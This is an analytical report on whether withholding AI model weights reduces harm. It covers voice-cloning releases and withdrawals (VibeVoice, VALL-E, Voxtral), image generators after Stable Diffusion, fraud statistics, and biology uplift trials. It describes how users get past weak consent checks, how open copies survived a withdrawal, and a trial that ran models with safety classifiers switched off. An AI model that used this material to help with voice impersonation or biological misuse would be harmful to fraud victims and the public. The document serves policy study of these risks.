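The speech model behind Unmute, Kyutai TTS 1.6B, followed on 3 July. It can match a speaker's voice, intonation and mannerisms from a ten-second sample, but Kyutai (2025) did not release the cloning function directly, "to prevent abuse". On the project page, Kyutai said it withheld the encoder because it wanted people's voices to be cloned only with their consent. It instead gave users hundreds of ready-made voices, many from existing research datasets.

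Kyutai had considered and rejected watermarks. It explained on the model card that users of an open model can easily switch a watermark off, and that in its early experiments the watermarks of existing speech models did not survive simple audio processing. This is a serious objection to publishing a full voice cloner and relying on a watermark to trace abuse. It matters less for a hosted service, where users cannot switch the watermark off, although they could still process the audio afterwards.

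To expand the collection, Kyutai invited people to donate their voices. It told donors in its *Terms of Use* that it planned to publish their recordings under an open licence and could not control what others did with them. A donor therefore agrees to far more than a speaker who records a consent statement for Azure, because that statement names the one company that may use the voice.

According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, it released the voice model Pocket TTS about six months later, in January 2026. The model has only 100 million weights, few enough to run in real time on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. People who run it on their own computers can clone a voice from any audio sample.

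Kyutai's remaining safeguards for Pocket TTS were mostly legal. According to a copy of the model card, *Pocket TTS*, users had to log in and review conditions before downloading the model. The conditions prohibit cloning a voice without explicit and lawful consent, as well as fraudulent calls and other deception. They give Kyutai grounds to object to abuse, but someone planning a fraud would accept them anyway.

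Kyutai does not appear to have published the encoder for the older model. Withholding it now protects few people, since anyone can download a free voice-cloning model from Kyutai itself. The Qwen team also published Qwen3-TTS in full in January 2026. With so many alternatives available, Kyutai may have decided that its earlier restriction no longer achieved much.

### Mistral's Voxtral TTS

Mistral built its reputation on open-weight text models. On 26 March 2026 it released Voxtral TTS, its first model for generating speech, which has 4 billion weights and can run on a modern laptop, as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) reported.

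Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Voxtral TTS* that the full model needs only three seconds of audio to clone a voice. Native speakers preferred its cloned voices to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a closed commercial model, in 68.4% of comparisons.

Mistral's model card for Voxtral, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, advertises 20 preset voices and "easy adaptation to new voices". But when people who download the model supply a voice sample, the software stops with an error because the public weights do not include the encoder, according to a guide also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models.

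Mistral does not appear to have given a reason for the omission, but there is an obvious commercial one. Mistral offers cloning from a three-second sample as a hosted service on its website. Slator reported in *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* that Mistral charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text and that customers can customise voices only on its platform.

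Mistral also limits Voxtral TTS to non-commercial use, although it released earlier Voxtral models, which transcribe and interpret speech, under Apache 2.0. On the model card, Mistral attributes this restriction to the licence of the preset voices. That may be true, but Mistral could have recorded other voices if it had wanted businesses to use the download. Safety may also be a motive, since hosted access lets Mistral monitor voice cloning and ban people who abuse it.

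### Microsoft's VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 as a tool for producing long conversations, such as podcasts. A user supplies a script and a voice sample for each speaker. The model can then generate up to 90 minutes of speech, with up to four speakers taking turns much as people do.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VibeVoice Technical Report*, achieved this length by compressing sound much more than EnCodec does. Their encoder turns 24,000 numbers per second into 7.5 frames, whereas EnCodec uses 600 tokens per second at the setting in VALL-E. For 90 minutes of speech, the count is:

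90 minutes × 60 seconds × 7.5 frames per second = 40,500 frames

The script adds about half as many tokens as the speech, for a total of roughly 61,000, which fits within the model's limit of 65,536. With EnCodec, the speech alone would have taken more than 3 million tokens.

Microsoft published two versions of VibeVoice, built on language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The team asked 24 listeners to rate eight long conversations produced by several models. The 7B version scored 3.76 on average, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro preview at 3.66 and a preview of ElevenLabs v3 at 3.40. Individual ratings varied so much that the lead over Google means little, but VibeVoice was clearly competitive with commercial products.

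The larger version also imitated voices much better, with a speaker similarity of 0.692 in these conversations, against 0.548 for the smaller one. On the short English recordings of the Seed-TTS test, the smaller version scored 0.689 for similarity, slightly above F5-TTS, but made more word errors. It would therefore have given a fraudster who wanted a short fake message little advantage over F5-TTS. VibeVoice was more useful for faking a long interview or discussion, which earlier open models did not do well.

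Peng and colleagues warned in the report that people might use the model for impersonation, fraud or disinformation, and recommended it only for research. According to *vibevoice-models*, a later collection of copies, Microsoft had also added a spoken notice that the audio was AI-generated, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests to detect patterns of abuse. However, users could still supply a recording of someone who had not agreed, and Microsoft could not control how they used the model on their own computers.

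### The withdrawal and the copies

On 4 September, ten days after the release, Microsoft deleted the 7B model from Hugging Face and took down the project's GitHub page, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup that volunteers put online. The page returned the next day without the code. Microsoft explained that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

In its original statement, preserved in the backup, Microsoft said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could hardly have met that condition, because copies of the model were already circulating. On the project's current page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft omits the condition and says only that it removed the code.

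Microsoft has not publicly described the misuse in detail. A copy of its documentation from September 2026, *VibeVoice-TTS*, has the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation instructions. The wording is stronger than the original statement, but without examples or numbers, readers cannot tell how much of the misuse was fraud and how much was, say, unauthorised parody. It is also unclear how many of the people who misused VibeVoice would have used another open model if it had not existed.

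The model remained available after Microsoft withdrew it. Microsoft had released it under the MIT licence, which allows copying and redistribution. The volunteers behind the backup had saved the code about two days before the deletion, and they also saved the models. In August 2026, another Hugging Face account still offered the 7B version, Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, with its cloning function intact.

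Microsoft had removed its VibeVoice code and disabled its demonstration, but the weights of the smaller version were still on the company's Hugging Face account in August 2026, as Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* shows. The removals would have stopped people who needed simple instructions, though a programmer could still combine the weights with a copy of the code.

### What Microsoft published afterwards

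On 3 December 2025, three months after the withdrawal, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. This time Microsoft left out the encoder to prevent users from creating their own voice files, according to a copy of its model card, *VibeVoice*. It kept the spoken notice and the watermark, and its terms prohibited impersonation without recorded consent. Users who wanted another voice could ask Microsoft for one (Microsoft, 2025, preserved copy of the project page).

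Microsoft added more preset voices on 16 December, including some in nine other languages. In January 2026 it published VibeVoice-ASR, which transcribes up to an hour of speech and identifies who is speaking. These were the models in the family by mid-2026:

| Model | What it does | Status on Microsoft's own pages |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-TTS 1.5B | Generates long conversations from voice samples | Weights available, code removed |
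| VibeVoice-TTS 7B | The same, with better imitation | Weights and code removed |
| VibeVoice-Realtime | Reads text aloud in preset voices | Weights and code available, encoder left out |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Turns speech into text | Weights and code available |

Realtime became popular despite the restriction. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection showed 649,000 downloads for Realtime and 35,000 for the 1.5B cloning model. Such counts normally cover the previous month. Realtime's downloads show that a speech model can be useful to many people without voice cloning. The figures do not measure demand for cloning, because the missing code must have reduced downloads of the cloning model.

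### VibeVoice and VALL-E

Microsoft published VibeVoice with a warning about impersonation very similar to the one it had given for VALL-E 2, which it withheld. The two projects shared at least one Microsoft researcher, Furu Wei, who co-wrote the papers on both.

One possible explanation is that releasing a voice model would have added less harm by August 2025, when F5-TTS had been available for ten months. But the same reasoning would have allowed Microsoft to publish VALL-E 2, and it did not.

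Microsoft more likely decided case by case. The VibeVoice team presented its model as a way to make podcasts, and cloning may have seemed incidental, whereas VALL-E's main achievement was imitating a voice it had not been trained on from three seconds of speech. This difference would not matter to a potential victim, because both models accept a recording of anyone.

Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E looks more sensible after VibeVoice, a voice cloner the company released with warnings and safeguards. Microsoft found misuse within days and could not recall the model. But the episode doesn't show how much more harm people could have done with an open VALL-E 2 than they already could with F5-TTS.

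VibeVoice-Realtime makes the remaining secrecy around VALL-E 2 harder to explain. In Microsoft's comparison on LibriSpeech, Realtime did better than VALL-E 2 on both speaker similarity (0.695 against 0.643) and word error rate (2.0% against 2.4%). Microsoft was therefore willing to publish a generator of this quality, provided users could not add their own voices. It could not easily publish VALL-E 2 with the same restriction, because that model uses a public encoder.

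### Which developers held

By the definitions used for the other cases, the outcomes are:

| Model | What the developer kept closed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | Weights and code | Held |
| VALL-E and VALL-E 2 | Weights and code | Held |
| MegaTTS 3 | Encoder, which outsiders replaced | Partly held |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | Encoder | Partly held, but gave way on cloning with Pocket TTS |
| Voxtral TTS | Encoder | Partly held |
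| VibeVoice-TTS | Nothing at first | Did not hold, and withdrew too late |
| VibeVoice-Realtime | Encoder | Partly held |

Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS in full and became more cautious after seeing how people used it, the opposite of OpenAI's approach with GPT-2. Because Microsoft had not withheld the model before publishing it, the release is not strictly a case of a developer giving way.

These developers were unusually cautious about copying voices, but not about speech in general. Microsoft and Mistral released speech transcription models with few restrictions, and Meta released Llama 2 a month after withholding Voicebox, so a general preference for closed models cannot explain their caution about voice cloning. Voice cloning is easy to misuse without technical skill, and the victim is often a specific person who never consented. Developers can therefore foresee its potential harm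 more easily than that of a general text model.

A developer also gives up less by restricting a speech model than by restricting a text model. The developer can remove voice cloning by leaving out the encoder and still release a program that reads text aloud. A text model has no separate part that writes fraudulent emails, so a developer cannot remove that ability without also removing the ability to write ordinary ones.

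The commercial explanation fits Mistral best, because Mistral sells the function it left out of its download. It fits Kyutai less well, because Kyutai is a non-profit and later gave away a voice cloner. Kyutai's reversal and the full release of Qwen3-TTS show that concern about voice cloning does not always lead developers to withhold it.

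## DALL-E 2 and Imagen after Stable Diffusion

In mid-2022, OpenAI was admitting people to its image generator DALL-E 2 from a waiting list, and Google had described its own image generator, Imagen, but had not let the public try it. On 22 August, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable model. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later, and Google eventually put Imagen into paid and consumer products, but neither company published its model's weights.

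### Two closed image generators

DALL-E 2 and Imagen both turn a written description into a picture by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. Imagen first makes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, which two further models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in April 2022 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and in May it began adding up to 1,000 people a week. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) explained that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use and improve its safety system before adding people faster. OpenAI also asked early users not to share realistic images of faces.

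OpenAI's automated checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and staff confirmed about 30% of those as violations, which works out to fewer than 1.5 per 10,000 images. But OpenAI had chosen many of these users, and they knew they could lose their accounts, so the figure is weak evidence of how the general public would have behaved.

Google restricted Imagen more than OpenAI restricted DALL-E 2. Saharia, Chan and colleagues announced Imagen in May 2022 in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, but released neither the code nor a public demo. They worried that people would use such models for harassment and misinformation. They also distrusted their training data, part of which came from LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images and captions in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and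 harmful stereotypes.

Google's early tests suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Its pictures of people were also less convincing than its other pictures. When raters had to choose the more realistic of two images, they picked Imagen's over a real photograph about 39% of the time, and about 44% when the test left out pictures of people.

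These reasons help explain why Google did not offer even hosted access. A company can ban a user who makes fake news photographs, but bans do not stop a biased model from giving biased pictures to other users. Saharia and colleagues did not rule out future access, and planned to look for a way to allow outside auditing without "unrestricted open-access".

### How good Stable Diffusion was

Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion's weights to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The weights leaked before the planned public release. After the official release on 22 August, anyone could download the model and use it commercially under a licence that set conditions on use. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released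 the whole thing".

Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer could provide. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety filter, on by default, that users could adjust. ETCentric noted that, unlike DALL-E 2, the model had no filter against images of public figures.

OpenAI had unintentionally helped its competitor. Stable Diffusion interprets the user's description with part of CLIP, OpenAI's open-weight model for matching images with text.

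Two groups of researchers compared Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2 that autumn. In *TeTIm-Eval*, Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti (2022) showed 183 people a caption with two pictures, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, people would be right half the time. In *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark*, Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues (2022) had 20 graduate students rate pictures from 1 to 5 on three tasks, with 30 prompts each, and converted the ratings to percentages.

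| Test | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often people identified the real picture (lower is better) | 62% | 63% |
| Rating for drawing the right number of objects | 54.4% | 65.7% |
| Rating for realistic faces | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| Rating for objects of a given shape | 57.6% | 56.8% |

The one-point difference in the first test is too small to be meaningful, since each model received only about 1,000 answers. Three older generators in the same test did worse, at 71% to 73%. In the second test, DALL-E 2 was clearly better at counting and faces. Its true lead on faces may be larger, because its content filter blocked at least one prompt and the students seem to have given the missing picture the lowest mark.

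Stable Diffusion was a reasonable substitute for DALL-E 2 for most purposes, though not quite as good. It was probably more useful for making fake pictures of politicians, because DALL-E 2 blocked such requests.

Imagen is harder to compare with Stable Diffusion because Galatolo and colleagues had no access to it and left it out. In Google's own tests, raters preferred Imagen both to DALL-E 2 and to Latent Diffusion, an earlier model with the same design as Stable Diffusion. Google also reported FID scores of 7.27 for Imagen and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. FID measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. In August 2022, Google therefore probably still had a better model than any that the public could download.

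### Wider access, closed weights

Both companies gave more people access over the following months and years:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | OpenAI admits 200 people to DALL-E 2 |
| 18 May 2022 | OpenAI announces up to 1,000 new users a week |
| 20 July 2022 | OpenAI starts inviting 1 million people and selling extra credits |
| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights |
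| 28 September 2022 | OpenAI removes the waiting list |
| 3 November 2022 | OpenAI lets developers build DALL-E into their own products |
| 2023 | Google sells access to Imagen through Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models |
| February 2024 | Google adds Imagen 2 to its chatbot, Bard |

OpenAI required users to accept its content policy throughout, and Google's customers sent their requests to Google's servers. Neither company appears to have ever published the weights of DALL-E 2 or Imagen. Access to a closed model can therefore change greatly after a competitor's open release while the developer still keeps the weights to itself.

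For OpenAI, widening access to DALL-E 2 was a cheaper way to compete than publishing its weights. OpenAI charged $15 for 115 requests, or about 13 cents each (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022), while someone with a suitable computer could run Stable Diffusion for the cost of the electricity. But many people had no such computer, and DALL-E 2 was easier to use. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, found that DALL-E 2 produced good realistic images from simple prompts, whereas Stable Diffusion's were less polished. A waiting list kept these potential customers out, and publishing the weights would have let other companies sell them the same model.

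### Did Stable Diffusion cause the change?

OpenAI removed DALL-E 2's waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release, and some observers linked the two. The Algorithmic Bridge gave the trend towards open source as one reason for OpenAI's timing. In reporting the decision, VentureBeat noted that other image generators had become easier to access, naming Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, a hosted service that had opened to the public in mid-July.

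Altman's email to the board on 1 October, three days after OpenAI ended the waiting list, is stronger evidence that the company was watching Stability AI. But the email was about publishing a small language model and does not explain the decision on DALL-E 2.

In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI gave a different reason for ending the waitlist. It credited what it had learned from users, filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and new ways to detect misuse. It did not mention competitors. A company has an obvious motive to describe a commercial decision this way, but the explanation fits OpenAI's statement in May that it hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system.

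The dates also suggest that Stable Diffusion was not the main reason OpenAI expanded access to DALL-E 2. OpenAI made its largest expansion on 20 July, a month before Stability AI published the weights. If it had kept admitting 1,000 people a week, as it began doing in mid-May, it would have added about 19,000 by the end of September, when DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users. If competition prompted the July expansion, Midjourney, which was also closed, is at least as likely a cause as Stable Diffusion.

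Stable Diffusion might even have made OpenAI more careful. In *OpenAI removes the waitlist for DALL-E 2, allowing anyone to sign up*, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI took a conservative approach to avoid the growing controversy around Stable Diffusion. That could explain why OpenAI kept strengthening its filters while it gave more people access to DALL-E 2.

Most likely, OpenAI was already moving toward open access and Stable Diffusion brought the last step forward, perhaps by weeks or months. That step still mattered, as *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports more than 3 million users, twice as many as five weeks earlier.

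The case is weaker for Google. According to a September 2022 Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Will Remove Its Waitlist for DALL-E, Giving Anyone Immediate Access*, Google had said that Imagen was not ready for the public. By the time Google sold access in 2023, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which put Google under much broader pressure to turn its research into products. Stable Diffusion may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

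### Open and closed image models in late 2026

More than four years after Stable Diffusion, open image models have caught up with closed ones on some tests. On 25 November 2026, Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, an image generator with about 30 billion parameters. The licence covers only non-commercial research and evaluation, and Nvidia suggests running the model on four H100 processors, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). The Chinese news site also reported that Nvidia's full system beat OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on several tests.

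Nvidia's full system is much more than the model people can download. Other AI models plan the picture, ask the generator for several versions and choose the best. In the configuration with the highest scores, those other models are OpenAI's own GPT-6. Chen, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, also reported scores for the generator alone and for SenseNova-U1.5, a smaller open-weight model from another developer:

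| Benchmark | What it tests | Nvidia's generator alone | Nvidia's system with GPT-6 | SenseNova-U1.5 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Following a description | 81.0 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| GenEval2 | The same, with a newer test | 31.7 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 81.0 |
| LongTextBench | Long text in pictures | 94.3 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 96.0 |
| CVTG-2K | Complex arrangements of text | 84.1 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 90.0 |
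| OneIG | Several abilities, including style and variety | 52.8 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Bench | Several abilities, including realism | 46.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 65.2 |
| BizGenEval | Slides, charts and posters | Not reported | 86.0 | Not reported | 83.2 |

The full system beat GPT Image 2 on five of the seven tests, but the generator alone beat it only on OneIG, by about one point. SenseNova-U1.5 is better evidence that open models have caught up in some areas, because it beat GPT Image 2 on four of six tests without help from a closed model. It led by 3 to 5 points on those four tests but trailed by 26 on GenEval2 and 12 on Qwen-Image-Bench. Nvidia took competitors' scores from published reports and used the lower figure when sources disagreed, which may slightly favor its own system.

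Nvidia also held back the models that write code for charts and web pages and the software that coordinates the system, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*. Nvidia said it would release both after legal clearance but gave no date.

Nvidia's comparison does not include OpenAI's newest image models, Images 2.5 (launched in September 2026) and Images 2.6 (launched on 4 November). OpenAI offers Images 2.6 through ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API, and has not published the weights. Google's current image models, the Nano Banana series, are also closed.

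Hosted image generation has become a very large business since 2022. DALL-E 2's users were making about 14 million images a week when OpenAI removed the waiting list. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people were making more than 3 billion a week with the company's models by September 2026. Keeping the weights closed also lets OpenAI keep its filters in place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes classifiers that check the user's text, any uploaded picture and the finished image before the user sees it.

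Neither reason applies strongly to DALL-E 2 itself any more. OpenAI planned to switch off DALL-E 2 and its successor DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to Chatly's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). As with Anthropic's oldest Claude models, publishing the weights would have lost OpenAI few sales, and better open image models were already available. OpenAI directed developers to its newer hosted models instead.

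## Whether withholding still reduced harm

By October 2024, anyone could download F5-TTS to clone a voice, but Microsoft still kept VALL-E 2 private. If the two models were interchangeable, publishing VALL-E 2 would have added almost no harm beyond what existing tools already made possible.

Withholding a model could still help in four ways, and each would need different evidence:

| Possible benefit | How it would reduce harm | Evidence that would show it |
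|---|---|---|
| The closed model is better or easier to use | Some people would succeed with it who fail with the open one | Trials in which people attempt the same task with each model, or crime reports that identify the tool |
| Delay | Defenders get time to prepare | Dated records of what banks, phone companies and others changed before an open equivalent appeared |
| Fewer sources | Investigators can more easily work out who made a fake | Comparisons of how often they succeed with hosted and open models |
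| Influence | Other developers also hold back | Statements in which a developer gives another's restraint as its reason |

Withholding a model's weights helps mostly before an open equivalent exists. If Microsoft had released VALL-E's weights in January 2023, criminals could have downloaded a good voice cloner about 14 months earlier than they did. Once an equivalent is available, withholding the weights delays access only to whatever the closed model does better.

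The main evidence that withholding a model influences other developers is that Connor Leahy and others decided not to publish their replicas of GPT-2, though that restraint lasted only months. The VoiceCraft team acknowledged the same dangers of voice cloning as Microsoft but still published its model.

### What the fraud figures can show

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

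Only a small part of that money, just over $5 million, was lost to scams in which a caller imitates a loved one in distress. Investment scams accounted for $632 million. In those scams, criminals often use AI to write messages to thousands of people at once, although some also fake the voices of celebrities and executives.

The true figures could be much higher. The FBI applies the "AI Related" label when a complaint refers to AI, so the count excludes victims who never realised a voice was fake. It can also include people who wrongly suspected AI. The bureau did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so we cannot compare these figures with the years before F5-TTS.

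Broader figures are larger but even less specific. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of over $3.5 billion, but these include impersonation by email, by text message and by people using their own voices. The FTC said that reported losses to all types of fraud rose by about 25% to a record $16 billion. An FTC official said that reported losses were only a fraction of the real total, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

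These statistics do not record which voice model a criminal used, and victims can rarely say. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, received a call from someone who sounded like his son, crying and saying he was in jail after a car accident. Schildhorn was about to send money when his real son rang. Someone in his position could not tell from the call whether the voice came from a downloaded model or a paid service.

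The figures therefore cannot show whether Microsoft or OpenAI prevented any fraud by withholding a model. VibeVoice might have provided a rough test, but Microsoft published no figures on the misuse it found.

### Whether people can hear the difference

A better voice cloner adds harm only if existing ones leave room for improvement. Researchers have tested how often listeners notice a clone:

| Study | Listeners | What they judged | Result |
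|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 304 | Whether two clips came from the same person | The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs of a speaker and their clone, 100% of pairs from one real speaker, and 11% of pairs from two similar-sounding people |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | Whether a clip was real or AI-generated | Correct for 61% of clones and 67% of real voices |
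| Lavan and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | Whether a voice was human or AI-generated | Called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human |
| Lavan and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 50 | The same | Called 70% of clones and 72% of real voices human |

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) copied the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial hosted service. They did not tell listeners that some voices might be artificial until the second task, in which listeners still misjudged about four clones in ten.

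Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also used ElevenLabs, giving it about four minutes of speech from each of 40 people. They measured listeners' ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart with a statistic called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that listeners cannot tell clones from real voices at all. Using the group averages from the first experiment, the result is:

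d′ = z(0.62) − z(0.58) ≈ 0.305 − 0.202 ≈ 0.10

Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and also got an average of 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. In the second experiment, the average was 0.13, which was significant but tiny.

Both studies used short clips of strangers' voices. Barrington's clips averaged about five seconds, and Lavan's study used real and cloned recordings with breaths and background noise removed. A parent knows their child's voice much better than these listeners knew the speakers, but a frightened parent on a bad line has disadvantages that the listeners did not.

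A larger study from November 2026 found clones less convincing. *VIPBench* (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on whether two clips came from the same speaker. Its results suggest that listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same speaker about 59% of the time, compared with 26% for real recordings of two different people. The rate may be lower than Barrington's 83% because the studies used different cloning software and speakers.

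In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals, though easier to understand. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that people have some ability to notice synthetic speech, but that this ability is too inconsistent to rely on.

None of these experiments compared VALL-E 2 or Voice Engine with an open model, but they suggest that a withheld model could fool few additional people in a short voicemail from a stranger, where a cheap commercial service already fools many. It could make more difference in a long, unscripted call. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were better at spotting clones when clips were longer or unscripted, so a model that handled such speech well would leave them fewer clues. Outsiders do not know whether either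 withheld model could handle it well.

### Hosted services and the New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls, and Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the recording for $150. According to Barrington and colleagues, Carpenter used ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, so he didn't need a leaked model or any programming skill.

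Because ElevenLabs kept the weights closed and ran the software on its own servers, it could have prevented this misuse by refusing the job.

More than a year later, many services still made little effort to do so. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six commercial tools. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement, but the testers thought people could easily get around it. Resemble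 AI's safeguards were also somewhat better than a tick box, but not reliable.

Six companies are a small sample, and the test measured how easily someone could clone a voice, not how many criminals did. Some of the services may have improved since, but in July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify over its cloning practices.

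A year after OpenAI said that any broad release of voice cloning should verify the original speaker, Consumer Reports found that four of the six companies had still not adopted this precaution, one of the most obvious available. This is some evidence against the argument that withholding a model gives others time to prepare, although banks and phone companies may have used the time better.

The test also changes the comparison between open and closed models. For a fraudster who can't install software, the realistic alternative to VALL-E 2 was often a hosted service with weak checks rather than F5-TTS. Publishing VALL-E 2's weights would have helped such a person little while some hosted services required only a ticked box. If all hosted services introduced strict checks, open models would become more attractive to criminals, and withholding a better or simpler model would protect more people.

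The robocall offers some support for the argument about tracing. Kramer was fined $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, was fined $1 million. A hosted service can keep account details, payment records and logs of what each customer generated, while someone running an open model leaves none of these with its developer. It is unclear how much ElevenLabs' records helped in this case. By late 2024, investigators had several open voice cloners to consider, so one more would have made their work only slightly harder.

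### What models add to biological misuse

For text models, researchers have come closer to measuring marginal harm by running uplift trials, which compare how well people do with access to a model and how well a comparable group does without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, as the biology studies below show.

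*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI models, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

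Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. But the AI group did better at many intermediate steps and got further on 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

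Models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices with AI models scored 41%, compared with 10% for those with only the internet. Answering questions is much easier than making an experiment work, which probably explains most of the difference.

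Both studies compared people who had access to AI models with people who did not. Neither tested how much an open model adds when closed ones are available, or how much publishing a closed model's weights would add when open models already exist. The laboratory trial used closed models without classifiers, so its results roughly indicate the effect an open model of similar ability might have had in mid-2025.

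Reflection, an AI company, addressed the second comparison before releasing its first open-weight model in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. One expert scored the plans against a list of necessary elements.

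| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | Below 56 | 56 |

One person produced about 85% of the Kimi group's total, so the difference in means is poor evidence about the two models. The trial can't establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model offered novices material help, because it had no group without a model, and ten people are too few to rule out a risk that affects one user in twenty. It gives only weak evidence that Beam added little to what people could already do with K3.

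Reflection also compared 13 open models on standard tests. All of them scored between 48% and 61% on the questions about human pathogens, well above the expert benchmark of 31%. Beam scored highest, one point above K3. Beam also refused about 65% of the high-risk biology prompts, but ten of the 13 models refused 36% or fewer, even before anyone had tried to remove their safeguards.

### Two readings of the same results

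One reading of the evidence is that open models add little risk, so withholding another model of similar ability would prevent very little harm. Most novices failed with or without AI, and they still needed equipment, materials and manual skill. OpenAI altered gpt-oss for a test and found only a small advance over existing open models.

The other reading is that models contribute more as they improve. Hong's participants used models from mid-2025, and by late 2026 people could download stronger ones. The models already helped with intermediate steps, and a somewhat better model might help people finish the work. It could also help a trained biologist more than a novice, which these trials did not test. If Amodei is right that biological attacks may be much quicker to develop than defences, even a small increase in the help models give is worrying.

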